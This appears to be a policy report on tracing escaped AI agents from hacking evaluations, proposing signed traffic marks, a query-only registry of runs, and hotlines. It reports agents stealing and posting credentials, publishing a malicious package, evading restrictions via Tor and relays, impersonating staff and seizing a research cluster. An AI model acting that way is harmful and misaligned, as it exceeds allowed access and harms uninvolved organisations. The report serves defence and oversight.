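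A website that checks signatures does so when a request arrives, but investigators may not look at the request until weeks later. They can then check that the signature was valid on arrival only if the server kept all three headers and the signed parts of the request, and if the public key is still available. Operators are supposed to remove expired keys from the directory, so a laboratory that wanted its signatures to help investigators would need to keep its old public keys available elsewhere, with the dates on which it used them.

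#### Where the standard stands

Web Bot Auth is widely used but unfinished. Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026) traces it from Cloudflare's proposal in May 2025 to the IETF's approval of a working group that October. The group adopted the protocol as a working draft on 1 September 2026. That version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

Adoption of request signing is uneven. Amazon's service for running agents signs its browser traffic. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the feature experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and reverse DNS. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse assistant and one of its crawlers around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), a researcher at the security company DataDome noticed the change, but signed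 requests were still a small share of the traffic.

These signatures identify commercial agents and crawlers, but no laboratory is known to sign its hacking evaluations this way. The draft would allow it, since a sender can include extra headers in the signature. If one of those headers carried a run number, the receiver could verify the operator and ask it about the record of that run. Commercial services are already starting to identify users behind an agent more precisely. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now act against a single account behind a shared agent by using a hashed user ID, a code that stands for the account.

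### Tracing one log line

Suppose a company finds this line in the log of its login server on a Saturday morning. The laboratory and its addresses are invented.

```
2026-11-14 02:17:43 UTC  203.0.113.24  POST /login  401  run=c41f88d2  signer=evals.lab.example
```

Someone at 203.0.113.24 tried to log in, and the server refused (code 401). The last two entries come from a trace header and the `Signature-Agent` header. The company keeps the complete headers in a separate file. Its staff can now trace the request:

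1. They look up the address in WHOIS. It belongs to a cloud company with thousands of customers, so this doesn't identify the operator.
2. They do a reverse lookup and get the name exit-3.evals.lab.example. Looking up that name returns 203.0.113.24, so the owner of lab.example has confirmed that the address is in use under its domain.
3. They request `/.well-known/probing.txt` from that name and receive the file below.
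4. They fetch the laboratory's public key and check the signature, which covers the run number. It is valid.
5. They find the laboratory's telephone number independently, in case the file is false, and report the time, the source address and the run number.
6. The laboratory finds run c41f88d2 in its records, confirms that the login attempt was part of it, and stops it.

```
Contact: mailto:duty-desk@lab.example
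Expires: 2026-12-31T23:59:59Z
Preferred-Languages: en
Description: AI security evaluations. Please quote the time, source address and run number.
```

The company could finish the first four steps in minutes without waking anyone at the laboratory. It would have learned whom to call, which is most of what it needed, from the reverse lookup alone. The signature also protects against an impostor, and the run number saves the laboratory from searching every evaluation that was active that night.

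### Where marks fail

#### Relays, stolen accounts and Tor

The trace above works because the request comes straight from the laboratory's network. In July, OpenAI's agents worked partly through other companies' services. A service that relays an agent's request sends it from the service's own address, so a mark based on OpenAI's addresses would have reached the relay but not Hugging Face. Investigators could still have asked the relay's owner for its logs and found the mark there. They would have had to contact another company for each relay in the chain, possibly over a weekend.

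When an agent uses a stolen or invented account, some people cannot see the mark on its traffic. The maintainer who refused the malicious code from AISI's agent saw only a false identity on GitHub, while GitHub could also see the source address. GitHub could not always have traced the agent from that address, because the agent sometimes used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions, and those requests came from the address of a Tor machine.

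An operator can reduce this problem by sending all outgoing traffic through a gateway that marks it and blocks Tor and unapproved relays, but this makes the test less like a real attack. AISI says it is building finer network controls that aim to preserve the realism its evaluations need. The gateway cannot block every relay, because an agent can build one on a site it is allowed to visit. In May, OpenAI's agents ran a relay on Hugging Face.

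The operator can also mark things the agent is likely to take with it. For example, it could leave an account name such as "run-c41f88d2-lab-example" and a password in the sandbox. If the agent tried that login on an outside system, the name would appear in the victim's log even if the connection came through Tor. The operator could also plant an access key to a service it controls and get an alert whenever someone used the key.

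The hostname that helped link the investigations by OpenAI and Hugging Face worked in much the same way, though nobody intended it as a mark. A laboratory could do this on purpose by giving its internal servers names that identify it, under a domain with a contact page. But an agent may never use or carry away what the operator plants. Anthropic's models got into some systems through weak passwords, and OpenAI's agents used credentials they stole from others. A model might also recognise a planted credential as a trap and leave it alone.

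#### Evaluations that should send no traffic

Nobody is likely to write a contact file for an evaluation that is supposed to have no internet access. A marking rule that applied only to evaluations with approved internet access would not have covered Anthropic's incidents, because the company believed its evaluations had no internet access.

The operator should therefore mark its networks, whatever it expects a particular evaluation to do. It would give a reverse DNS entry and a description file to every address through which its research machines could reach the internet. For OpenAI, this would have included the internet connection of its package server, through which the agents got out, and for Anthropic, addresses that its contractors used. Most of the work is done once per address, so marking a thousand runs takes little more effort than marking one.

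This still misses routes that the operator doesn't know about, and is hard to do when a cloud company assigns addresses that are shared or change often. A gateway that signs every web request would help with shared addresses, because the signature stays with the request. But the gateway has to decrypt a secure request before it can add the signature, and some programs refuse to connect when they detect this. Web signatures also don't cover other kinds of connection, such as an attempt to log in directly to a database.

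#### Copied marks

SANS Internet Storm Center's *Whose packet is it anyway* warns that attackers can publish a description file as easily as researchers can. An intruder could name a well-known laboratory in it. The victim might then respond less urgently, and the laboratory might receive angry calls about something it had not done. Vyncke and colleagues advise receivers who cannot confirm a mark to treat the traffic as unmarked. An unsigned mark therefore helps the victim decide whom to ask, but it is weak evidence that the activity was a test.

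Signatures make test markings much harder to copy, though they depend on the operator keeping its private key safe. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but receivers may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies of the directory. The operator should also keep the private key outside the sandbox, since an agent trained to find secrets might take it.

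#### Marks that the model can see

A mark can spoil an evaluation if it reveals to the model that it is being tested. The model may then behave more cautiously, and the operator will underestimate what it can do. It may instead become more reckless. Putting the word "test" in every request might have made Anthropic's models more convinced that their surroundings were simulated. AISI cannot say for certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

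The simplest precaution is to add the mark at the gateway, after the request has left the sandbox. The agent doesn't see the mark in its own request, but it could discover it by visiting a site that displays its visitors' headers or by looking up its own internet address. If a laboratory used the same signature and contact address for its commercial agents and its evaluations, a model that found them would learn who ran it but not that it was in a test. But an affected organisation then couldn't tell a test from a customer's misuse until the laboratory had checked the run number.

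Marks can also change how other people's systems respond. A site might block every request signed by a laboratory, which would make the laboratory's model look less capable than an unmarked attacker. Evidence from internet scanning suggests this effect can be small. In April 2024, Durumeric and colleagues scanned a tenth of all IPv4 addresses with and without the number that identifies the scanning tool ZMap, and found no statistically significant difference in how many services answered. Even Censys, among the most heavily blocked scanners, missed less than 5% of services because of blocking. But a scan only checks which services respond, and site owners may be much less tolerant of a marked agent that tries to log in.

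## Registries of running evaluations

A mark identifying traffic as a test is lost when an agent works through Tor or somebody else's account. A registry doesn't need such a mark. The operator records what its evaluations use, such as addresses, server names and test accounts, and an organisation under attack checks the traces it finds against that record. American police forces and nuclear-armed states have used comparable systems for years, and some of the failures are instructive.

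### Police operations

Undercover officers can look like criminals to colleagues who don't know them. In Detroit in 1986, uniformed officers shot and killed two undercover officers, and the police introduced rules for working in another precinct's area. Despite these rules, two undercover units fought each other at a drug house in 2017. According to ClickOnDetroit's *Body cam video shows fight between 2 groups of undercover Detroit officers*, the police chief blamed immaturity and poor communication.

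Event deconfliction systems look for such clashes automatically. NCIRC's *A Call to Action* (2013), a US guide for police leaders, explains that two operations conflict when details such as their time, date or location match. The guide recommends three systems: RISSafe, SAFETNet and Case Explorer. RISSafe belongs to RISS, a federally funded network of six regional centres, and works as follows:

1. An officer enters the place and time of a planned operation, such as a raid, a surveillance or an undercover drug purchase. The officer can do this online at any hour or contact a watch centre.
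2. Mapping software checks the location.
3. If another operation is planned nearby at about the same time, an alarm alerts the watch centre's staff.
4. The staff warn both sides, who then work out whether there is a real conflict.

Officers cannot see each other's entries. They learn of another operation only if it might clash with their own.

These systems are widely used. The Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas Program 2026 Report to Congress* (2025) covers 33 regional anti-drug programmes, all of which must provide a way to deconflict operations. Fifteen use Case Explorer, nine use RISSafe, and a group of nine owns and runs SAFETNet. The three systems are connected, so agencies do not all have to use the same one.

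In an undated leaflet, RISS reports more than 300,000 operations entered in RISSafe and more than 100,000 conflicts found, about one for every three operations. In one case, two task forces had planned drug purchases in the same apartment building. The Washington/Baltimore programme, W/B HIDTA (2026), counted 1,950 event deconflictions in 2025. These figures don't measure how many injuries the warnings prevented.

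The failures are better documented. *A Joint Review of Law Enforcement Cooperation on the Southwest Border* (2019), by the inspectors general of the US justice and homeland security departments, examined cooperation between the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) near the Mexican border. It surveyed all 2,948 agents stationed there, and a third replied. Of those who answered the question, 29% reported that an operation of theirs had overlapped with one by the other agency. Twenty-nine agents reported incidents in which someone mistook agents for criminals because of a failure to deconflict.

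In one case, HSI and the FBI used the same system and still raided the same house. HSI kept its entries for only 24 hours, whereas the local FBI practice was to keep them for at least six months. HSI's entry was gone by the time the FBI checked. The residents showed the FBI agents the business cards HSI had left, and the FBI paid about $3,000 for damage to the house.

In another case, FBI agents working on a kidnapping did not enter their operation in a deconfliction system because events were moving too fast. They mistook HSI agents at the scene for suspects and drew their weapons. The FBI also kept most corruption cases out of nationwide systems because the suspects could be police officers with access to those systems. Agents sometimes checked these cases through a more discreet federal coordination centre.

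### Military exercises and missile launches

Under the Vienna Document, the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) tell each other in advance about large military exercises. The practice goes back to 1975, when states gave notice of an exercise's purpose, forces, area and expected dates. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* lists the current thresholds for notice, including 9,000 troops and 250 battle tanks. At 13,000 troops, states also agree to admit observers, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).

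States can avoid announcing an exercise by staying below the thresholds or by holding it at short notice. The Wikipedia article *Vienna Document* describes a shift towards snap exercises, which the notification rules do not cover. In February 2022, states that asked about an exercise in Belarus were told that the forces were below the limit. Later that month Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. A government can still give notice voluntarily. In February 2025, BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* reported that Belarus had done so for a snap exercise already under way.

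A size threshold would work poorly for AI evaluations. Only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed in July were involved in its first three incidents, and their size would not have set them apart.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a narrower exchange in the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement (1988). Each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice contains the planned date, launch area and impact area. It goes only to the other government, through a special centre in each country, and is valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a new one.

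In its notice of a submarine launch, a state need only name the sea or the quarter of the ocean where the launch will take place. It also decides how large an impact area to declare, and doesn't have to say which type of missile it is testing. The other side can recognise the launch as a test without learning exactly where the submarine is.

The narrow scope probably helped the two sides agree. The Soviet side accepted the idea on a Sunday, and the foreign ministers signed the text that Tuesday, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The agreement is still in force. When Washington and Moscow stopped exchanging data under a larger arms treaty in 2023, Russia's deputy foreign minister said Moscow would keep sending the launch notices, according to China Daily.

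In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) compare the launch agreement with a more ambitious plan for a joint US-Russian centre to exchange launch data, which failed because of mistrust and disputes about missile defence. They conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last longer than broad, intrusive ones.

### A design for AI evaluations

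The registry described here does not exist. Its design is based on these police and military precedents. OpenAI has an internal index of evaluations, from which it removed ExploitGym on 20 July, but Hugging Face could not search it.

Each run would have an entry like this one, from an invented laboratory:

| Field | Example | What it could match |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Example Lab, with Example Contractor | Nothing directly; it identifies who can stop the run |
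| Time window | 13 November 2026, 18:00 UTC, to 16 November, 08:00 UTC | The time of the suspicious activity |
| Exit addresses | 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.31 | Source addresses in a victim's logs |
| Hostnames | packages.lab.example | Server names in files or commands the agent left behind |
| Test accounts | run-c41f88d2-lab-example | A login attempt on an outside system |
| Planted credentials | Fingerprint of an access key left in the sandbox | A key that someone tries to use elsewhere |
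| Fictional names | The company "Exampletown Freight" and the software package "exampletown-setup" | A real website or package with the same name |
| Duty contact | A telephone number staffed day and night | Nothing directly; it tells the victim whom to call |

The entry does not name the model, just as a launch notice need not name the missile. The software that starts a run should create the entry, because 141,006 entries are too many to type by hand. The registry should also cover training runs in which agents use tools. The OpenAI agent that used someone's Hugging Face token on 13 May was in training, so a registry limited to evaluations would have missed it.

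#### The query and the answer

An organisation that finds an intruder would submit the traces it has and when it saw them. It should do this for every serious intrusion, even if nothing suggests a laboratory. Hugging Face had no reason to suspect a test, so a service used only by organisations that already suspected one would not have helped it. One query would check every participating operator, so the victim would not have to guess which laboratory to call.

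If a trace matches, the victim gets the operator's duty contact and a reference number. The service alerts the operator at the same time, just as a police watch centre warns both sides. An operator that doesn't know its agent has escaped could learn of it from this alert and pause the run before the victim calls.

If nothing matches, the registry should return "no registered run used this trace" and a list of participating operators. This result does not rule out a test, but the organisation should keep treating the intruder as hostile. Even after a match, it should do so until the operator has confirmed the activity and stopped the run.

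Some matches are very weak evidence, because thousands of customers may share one cloud address, and agents and criminals use the same public paste services. An organisation that finds such a match should look for a second one, ideally on something unusual such as an internal hostname.

#### The log

The service would record who asked, what matched, when it alerted the operator and when the operator replied, which would show how long each step took. Operators would also have to keep their entries for the same period, or they could repeat the FBI and HSI's mistake. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so six months might have been too short, but a year would have covered all the known cases.

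### Matching without showing the lists

Both sides may want to keep their lists private, because a victim's traces can expose its weaknesses and revealing an operator's entries can spoil a test. They could instead compare hashes, which a public formula computes from each trace. The same text always produces the same hash, and there is no practical way to recover the text from its hash.

Hashing protects a long random access key, because nobody can guess the key and check whether its hash matches, but it does not protect an internet address. IPv4, the older and still common type, has only 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. A computer that calculates 100 million hashes a second can go through them all in 43 seconds and then look up the address behind any hash on the list. Mixing a secret word into every hash does not help against a participant who knows the word. Hostnames vary more,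 but an attacker could try common words such as "packages" and "builds" in front of a laboratory's domain.

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the items that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. One version works like this:

1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn each indicator into a number. They also agree on a large prime number, and after every calculation they keep only the remainder from dividing by that prime.
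2. The victim chooses a secret number *a*, raises its indicator *h* to the power *a*, and sends the result to the laboratory.
3. The laboratory raises this to its own secret power *b* and returns it. It also raises every number on its own list to the power *b* and sends those.
4. The victim raises each number from the laboratory's list to the power *a* and looks for the returned value among the results.

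If both sides have the same indicator, both calculations give *h* to the power *ab*, because the order of the powers makes no difference. Suppose the prime is 23, the victim's hostname becomes 4, and the secret powers are 3 and 5. The victim calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 18. The laboratory raises 18 to the fifth power, divides by 23 and returns the remainder, 3.

If the same hostname is on the laboratory's list, the laboratory raises 4 to the fifth power and sends the remainder, 12. The victim cubes 12, takes the remainder and also gets 3, so the results match. A different hostname that started as 9 would end up as 6. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers.

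The victim cannot test guesses on its own computer, because it doesn't know *b*. It could still submit guesses as queries, so the service needs to limit queries. At 1,000 a day, checking every IPv4 address would take nearly 12,000 years. But someone who suspected that a laboratory used a particular cloud company's machines could test a few hundred likely addresses in an afternoon, so the service would also need to know who was asking.

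In this version only the victim learns of the match, so the victim's software would have to alert the operator. The method also takes more engineering work and adds ways for a comparison to fail. Operators that trust a common host, such as a CERT, could start with an ordinary database that outsiders can search but not browse, as officers do with RISSafe.

### What a query could have saved Hugging Face

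OpenAI could have registered in advance only one of the traces that linked the two investigations on 20 July, the hostname of its package server. The server was OpenAI's own, and agents had been using it since at least May. OpenAI did not find the agents' outside storage account and the stolen credentials until it was cleaning up after the alert of 19 July.

Hugging Face could have made a query on 13 July at the earliest, once it had detected the intrusion. Neither company's report gives the date on which Hugging Face first saw the hostname, so the time saved depends on an unknown:

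| Hugging Face has the hostname by | Days saved | Time to recognition, from 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | 7 | 2 days |
| 16 July | 4 | 5 days |
| 17 July | 3 | 6 days |
| 20 July | 0 | 9 days |

Four days is a reasonable guess, because by 16 July Hugging Face had reconstructed much of the attack from its logs, which may well have included the hostname.

The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would have registered a server it thought of as internal, that Hugging Face would have routinely queried the registry, and that OpenAI's staff would have taken the match seriously. The last is not certain, since they decided on 27 June to let the run continue.

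Even the earliest match would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because the last recovered attacker action dates from 13 July. But if a match had led OpenAI to pause its hacking evaluations on 13 or 16 July, it might have prevented a later incident at OpenAI itself. OpenAI reported that on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines in its research environment and created connections that may have exposed part of it to the internet.

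### Objections to a registry

#### It records plans, not what the agent did

The UK AI Security Institute's agent invented identities on GitHub that no one could have registered in advance, and OpenAI's agents used stolen accounts. A record of what the operator intended would include neither the identities nor the accounts. The FBI agents in the kidnapping case similarly had no time to enter their operation.

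States faced a similar problem with missiles. Alberque and colleagues describe a 1971 US-Soviet agreement that required each side to give advance notice of launches towards the other's territory and to report certain unexplained incidents immediately. A registry could likewise combine entries made before a run with traces that software adds during it, such as outside addresses the agent contacts, accounts it creates and credentials it collects.

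In July, registering fingerprints of credentials might have worked better than registering the hostname. On 10 July an agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials to the message board on OpenAI's package server, and the next day agents shared a production credential there. If software had scanned that server for secrets and registered their fingerprints, Hugging Face could have checked the credentials it was revoking against the registry. The scan could also have warned OpenAI, a day before the break-in, that its agents held other people's credentials.

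The software can register only the activity it detects. If the agent connects through Tor, encryption may hide which site it visits and which account it uses there, unless the operator records the agent's actions inside the sandbox.

#### It exposes secret models and helps attackers

A laboratory may not want competitors to know when it is testing a new model. China refuses a formal launch-notification agreement with the United States for similar reasons, citing concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering, but it did notify the United States of a long-range missile test in 2024.

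A registry can work without revealing most details of an evaluation. A victim needs to know whom to call, but does not need to know what the model can do or what the evaluation measures. Laboratories could therefore register their machines under general names, without identifying the model. Anyone who could count the entries might still notice a burst of testing before a release, which is one reason not to let participants browse the registry.

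Attackers are the more serious concern, because they could use a full list to learn which machines ran powerful models without their usual safeguards and which test accounts to try. Each operator could therefore keep its own entries and answer queries through private matching, so there would be no central copy to steal.

An intruder could also copy a registered hostname or account name to make a real attack look like a test. A victim that finds a match knows which operator to ask, but the operator still has to show that the activity came from its run.

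#### Small operators stay out

Even established systems often have gaps in participation. The Hague Code of Conduct, an international arrangement under which states give notice of missile and space launches, has 145 member states, but China, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. In the US, 143 agents at the border told the inspectors general of the Justice and Homeland Security departments that they used no electronic system to check for overlapping investigations, although both departments' policies required one.

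Laboratories have some leverage over evaluators who need access to their unreleased models. Anthropic already asks such partners to follow its safety practices for hacking evaluations, and could add registration to those practices. Registering would take little work if the test software created the entries, and the service can be free to its users, as RISSafe is.

A university group can test an open-weight model without any laboratory's permission, so this pressure would not affect it. A laboratory might also not trust a registry in a rival country. Several registries could exchange queries, as the three police systems do, but some operators would still be missing. A "no match" answer should therefore list the operators that take part.

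#### An operator unaware of a leak has nothing to register

Anthropic and its contractor Irregular did not know that their test machines could reach the internet, so they would have had no reason to register activity outside the test environment. They could still have registered details of the scenarios, and in two of the first three incidents those details pointed to something in the real world.

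In the PyPI incident, a document in the test environment contained instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist. Anthropic reported that its model created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI. If Irregular, the contractor, had listed the package name in a registry of running evaluations, PyPI's staff could have found the operator with one query on the day they removed the package, and so could the security company whose scanner had run it. Irregular could have listed the name even if neither it nor Anthropic knew that the model had internet access.

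In the most serious incident, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. A registry could look up each invented name when the operator enters it and warn of a clash before the first run, much as RISSafe warns police before a raid. Operators should do the same check even without a registry.

The third incident, in which a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, had no such clue. A match would have required the contractor to register the addresses of all its machines, including those it did not expect to reach the internet.

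None of this helps an organisation that has noticed nothing, like the two that Anthropic reached in July, because it has no trace to submit.

### Public, closed or query-only

Operators could publish the entries, share them with approved members, or only answer queries about them:

| | Public list | Closed list | Query-only service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone | Approved members | Any organisation that identifies itself |
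| What users see | Every entry | Every entry | Only entries that match their traces |
| Nearest precedent | Hazard notices to pilots and ships | Vienna Document | RISSafe |
| Main advantage | A victim can search it at any hour without an account | Members can look for patterns across entries | It reveals little about tests or victims |
| Main drawback | Attackers and models can read it | Small victims have no access, and one leak exposes everything | The victim needs a trace that the operator registered |

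Publishing works for hazard notices because they can be vague. Authorities can tell pilots and ships to avoid an area for a few hours without mentioning that a missile will land there. An AI registry needs exact traces to find a match, and some of these become less useful once published. A model with web access could look up the fictional company it had to attack and discover that it was being tested. Later models might learn the name from their training data.

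A closed list would suit the large laboratories and platforms, which have staff to search it. But the security company in the PyPI incident had no connection with the test, and an open-source maintainer is even less likely to belong to such a scheme.

A query-only service suits most of the registry's fields best. It would let outsiders check a trace without seeing the full list, and it would work for any victim that could identify itself, whatever its size. Operators could still publish the addresses of their research machines, as many internet scanners do, while letting outsiders check test accounts, planted credentials and fictional names only through the query service.

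## Hotlines and contact rules between laboratories and affected organisations

A registry match gives the victim a telephone number, but someone has to be available to answer it. A laboratory that discovers from its records that its agent escaped must also tell the organisation whose systems the agent entered, even if the two have had no previous contact. In 2026 laboratories and affected organisations improvised both kinds of contact. No AI laboratory is known to offer a staffed line for organisations that suspect one of its agents has broken in.

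### Finding someone to tell

Suppose a laboratory's transcripts show that an agent logged in to the web server of a small freight company. The laboratory's staff can look for a contact in four places:

- *Role addresses.* RFC 2142, an internet standard from 1997, reserves mailbox names for particular jobs. Complaints about behaviour go to abuse@, and security matters go to security@. Anyone can guess the address, but the mailbox may not exist, or nobody may read it.
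- *security.txt.* An organisation can put a text file with this name in the `/.well-known/` folder of its website. The format, RFC 9116, requires a contact and an expiry date. According to SIDN's *A clear system for publishing vulnerability disclosure policies and contact info*, it was meant to replace a chaos of scattered and outdated pages.
- *Address-registry records.* WHOIS names the holder of the server's internet address and usually gives a contact for complaints. If the freight company rents its server, that contact belongs to the hosting company, which then has to pass the message on.
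- *Directories of security teams.* FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, lists its members and how to reach them. A small freight company is unlikely to have such a team.

#### How many organisations publish a contact

URIports' *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) found a security.txt file on only 12,510 of the million most popular domains, or 1.25%, up from 0.7% in April 2024. Some of the file's promoters have proposed putting the security contact in the domain name system instead, where it would remain available if the website failed. *DNS Security TXT, Five Years On* counted 181 domains that did so.

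Large companies do much better. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examined 40 leading German companies. In 2023, ten of them had the file, and the researchers could find no security contact for 20. In a later check, 35 had the file, and only three had neither the file nor a programme for receiving reports of security flaws. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), studies of organisations outside the technology sector generally report adoption percentages from the low single digits to the low double digits.

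Technology companies can be hard to reach too. *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025* (2025) checked 50 companies from a list of those that build a common software library into their hardware. It found no security.txt file, which gives contact details for reporting security problems, at 39 of them. When its author had tried to warn such companies about a security problem the year before, he gave up looking for a contact at one of them.

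A published contact can also be wrong. Poteat and Li (2021), in *Who You Gonna Call?*, followed the security.txt files on leading websites for 15 months and found faults in their information. Even a correct contact may not suit an emergency, because the file is meant for reporting security flaws and often leads to a mailbox or web form where staff sort reports during working hours. An intruder who controls the website can also change the file. A laboratory that has just learned of a break-in should therefore check the contact against a second source.

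#### Whether anyone responds

A delivered warning may still be ignored. For *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), researchers told 1,359 German website operators that their servers were leaking information. They collected the addresses by hand, which got far more messages delivered than in earlier studies. Letters raised the share of operators who fixed the problem by up to 25 percentage points compared with email. Describing how an attacker could exploit the leak sometimes lowered that share.

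These operators had a leak that nobody was known to have exploited. An organisation told that an AI agent has copied its customer data has more reason to act than they did, but also more reason to suspect fraud. A letter is too slow while a run is still active, but if the intrusion ended months ago and the organisation has not answered emails, the laboratory could send one by courier at little cost.

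### How contact worked in 2026

OpenAI first asked Hugging Face about the attack as a customer, on 16 or 17 July 2026. Hugging Face could answer a customer's question about its own data by checking what the intruder did to that customer's account, without comparing traces. To start a comparison, OpenAI would have had to send a few hostnames from its research network, but it had no reason to do so while it thought someone else was behind the attack.

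Hugging Face had earlier come into contact with a laboratory when it tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company switched to an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware identified the models that refused as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model.

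A model's refusal could include a telephone number for people who are dealing with an intrusion. Hugging Face could then have spoken to a laboratory's security staff before anyone suspected a test. That laboratory would not have been the one running the test, and its staff might not have thought of an evaluation either, since Anthropic had not yet begun its own review. Hugging Face would still have received the number when it needed help, and adding one to a refusal would take almost no effort.

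Anthropic had the opposite problem a week later, when it struggled to reach one of the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. Anthropic did not explain why in its disclosure. It encouraged other laboratories to search their records, but gave no phone number for organisations that suspected an Anthropic agent had been in their systems.

The number of notices then grew quickly. By 26 September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four were Australian government bodies. If the recipients had been a random sample of the million most popular domains, only one or two would have had a security.txt file, which lists security contacts.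 A laboratory notifying that many organisations needs a routine for finding contacts and a record of who has replied.

*OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) describes six further incidents that led OpenAI to update its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. Such a framework can set out when staff should disclose an incident they have found. An organisation with an intruder it cannot identify also needs someone to ask, because the laboratory may not have found the incident yet.

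An affected organisation may also need to contact an evaluator that few people outside the field have heard of. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October that involved the company Trajectory Labs and took place during an alignment evaluation. Agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff but accessed no private data. Because Epoch studies AI, it was better placed than most victims to work out whom to ask.

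Sometimes it is unclear whom to call. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects cases of agents acting on the public internet. In one post from October, a volunteer described a possible new agent task, searching historical newspapers through a web service, but could not identify the model or the operator.

### The US-Russian line over Syria

The United States and Russia ran a staffed deconfliction line for years while backing opposite sides in Syria's civil war. Russia intervened in September 2015, and both air forces were soon flying over Syria. On 20 October, the two countries signed a memorandum on air safety. According to the Pentagon, it included rules of conduct for aircrews, agreed radio frequencies and a ground communication line. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the ground line was a backup for crews who had trouble making contact in flight. The Pentagon kept the text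 secret at Moscow's request.

#### Hours, staff and scope

The US-led coalition's commander told The Globe Post (2017) that the line was open 24 hours a day. Two native Russian speakers in Qatar handled the conversations for the American side, according to a Reuters report carried by Pressenza. The two sides mainly told each other where their aircraft were. US commanders told The Washington Times (2017) that the airspace over Syria was becoming more complex as Islamic State lost territory. Junior officers staffed the line at first, but NDTV reported that generals later also used it.

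In the summer of 2017, ground forces backed by the United States and Russia began to come dangerously close to each other in Syria. The coalition's air headquarters in Qatar had been handling questions about ground troops but knew little about them. The coalition therefore set up a separate ground cell at its headquarters in Kuwait, with a senior officer who specialised in Russia and four interpreters. The cell had its own telephone line and email channel to the Russian headquarters in Syria. Its first director described the work in *Russian and American De-confliction Efforts in Syria* (Hamilton, 2018).

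Congress had forbidden the US military to cooperate with Russia in Syria, so the two sides could talk only about avoiding accidents and unintended escalation. That limit may have made the line easier to keep open, because neither side had to agree with the other about the war. Carnegie reviewed three years of the effort and found that talks on deeper military cooperation had produced no meaningful results.

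#### The disputed cases

In September 2017 the US cell told the Russians that the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), an American-backed force, had begun an operation on the east bank of the Euphrates. Russian and Syrian government forces then struck nearby several times, and an attack on 17 September wounded ten SDF fighters. The Americans used the line to warn that coalition advisers were with the SDF and that they would protect their forces. The two sides met in person that month and extended the river boundary between them.

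The Pentagon described strikes by Russian-backed forces that September as "accidental targeting", according to The Washington Times. Hamilton thought the attack of 17 September was deliberate and that Russia had used it to force a conversation about territory it wanted. If he is right, the hotline worked as intended but could not prevent the strike, because the Russians already knew who was there.

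On 7 February 2018 Syrian forces and Russian mercenaries attacked an SDF headquarters from a small area east of the river that the Americans had agreed to let them hold. The American response killed dozens to hundreds of the attackers. Hamilton thinks Russia probably at least knew of the attack beforehand, and suggests that it used mercenaries so that it could deny involvement. He still credits the deconfliction effort, which he helped to run, with preventing accidental escalation between the United States and Russia.

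The line could also be too slow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia Warns It Could Use Air Defenses Without Contacting US* reports a Russian spokesman's statement that missile crews would not have time to call before firing. The agreement did not end deliberate provocation either. Air Forces Central's *Russian unprofessional behavior over Syria* (2023) reports that Russian jets dropped flares near American drones twice in about a day in July 2023.

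#### What a laboratory could copy

A laboratory normally wants its escaped agent to stop, so deliberate attacks like those in Syria are less of a concern. Speed matters more, because an agent can copy a database before two people on a hotline call have finished introducing themselves. The laboratory's duty staff therefore need the power to pause runs before they are sure the agent is theirs.

The ground cell is the most useful part to imitate. A laboratory's customer support desk is in the same position with questions about intrusions as the air headquarters was with questions about troops. Calls about intrusions should go to people who can search evaluation records or wake someone who can.

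The comparison fails when the affected organisation has to work out whom to call. The two militaries knew each other's numbers and spoke regularly, but an organisation with an unknown intruder may have to call several laboratories that it has never dealt with.

### A proposed call script

The following script and deadlines are a proposal that no laboratory has adopted. The script gives each side enough information to start comparing evidence without handing over full logs or passwords.

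| Item | The affected organisation asks | The laboratory tells |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Name, employer and role | Name, employer and a case number |
| Time window | First and last activity it has seen, in universal time | First and last contact in its records, in universal time |
| Indicators | Its two or three most unusual traces, such as a hostname or account name | The addresses, accounts and files that the agent used |
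| Running or stopped | Whether the intruder is still active | Whether every run that could be involved has stopped, and when |
| Data touched | The kind of system affected, in one sentence | What the agent read, copied, changed or deleted, and where any copies are |
| Callback number | One that somebody will answer at any hour | One that somebody will answer at any hour |

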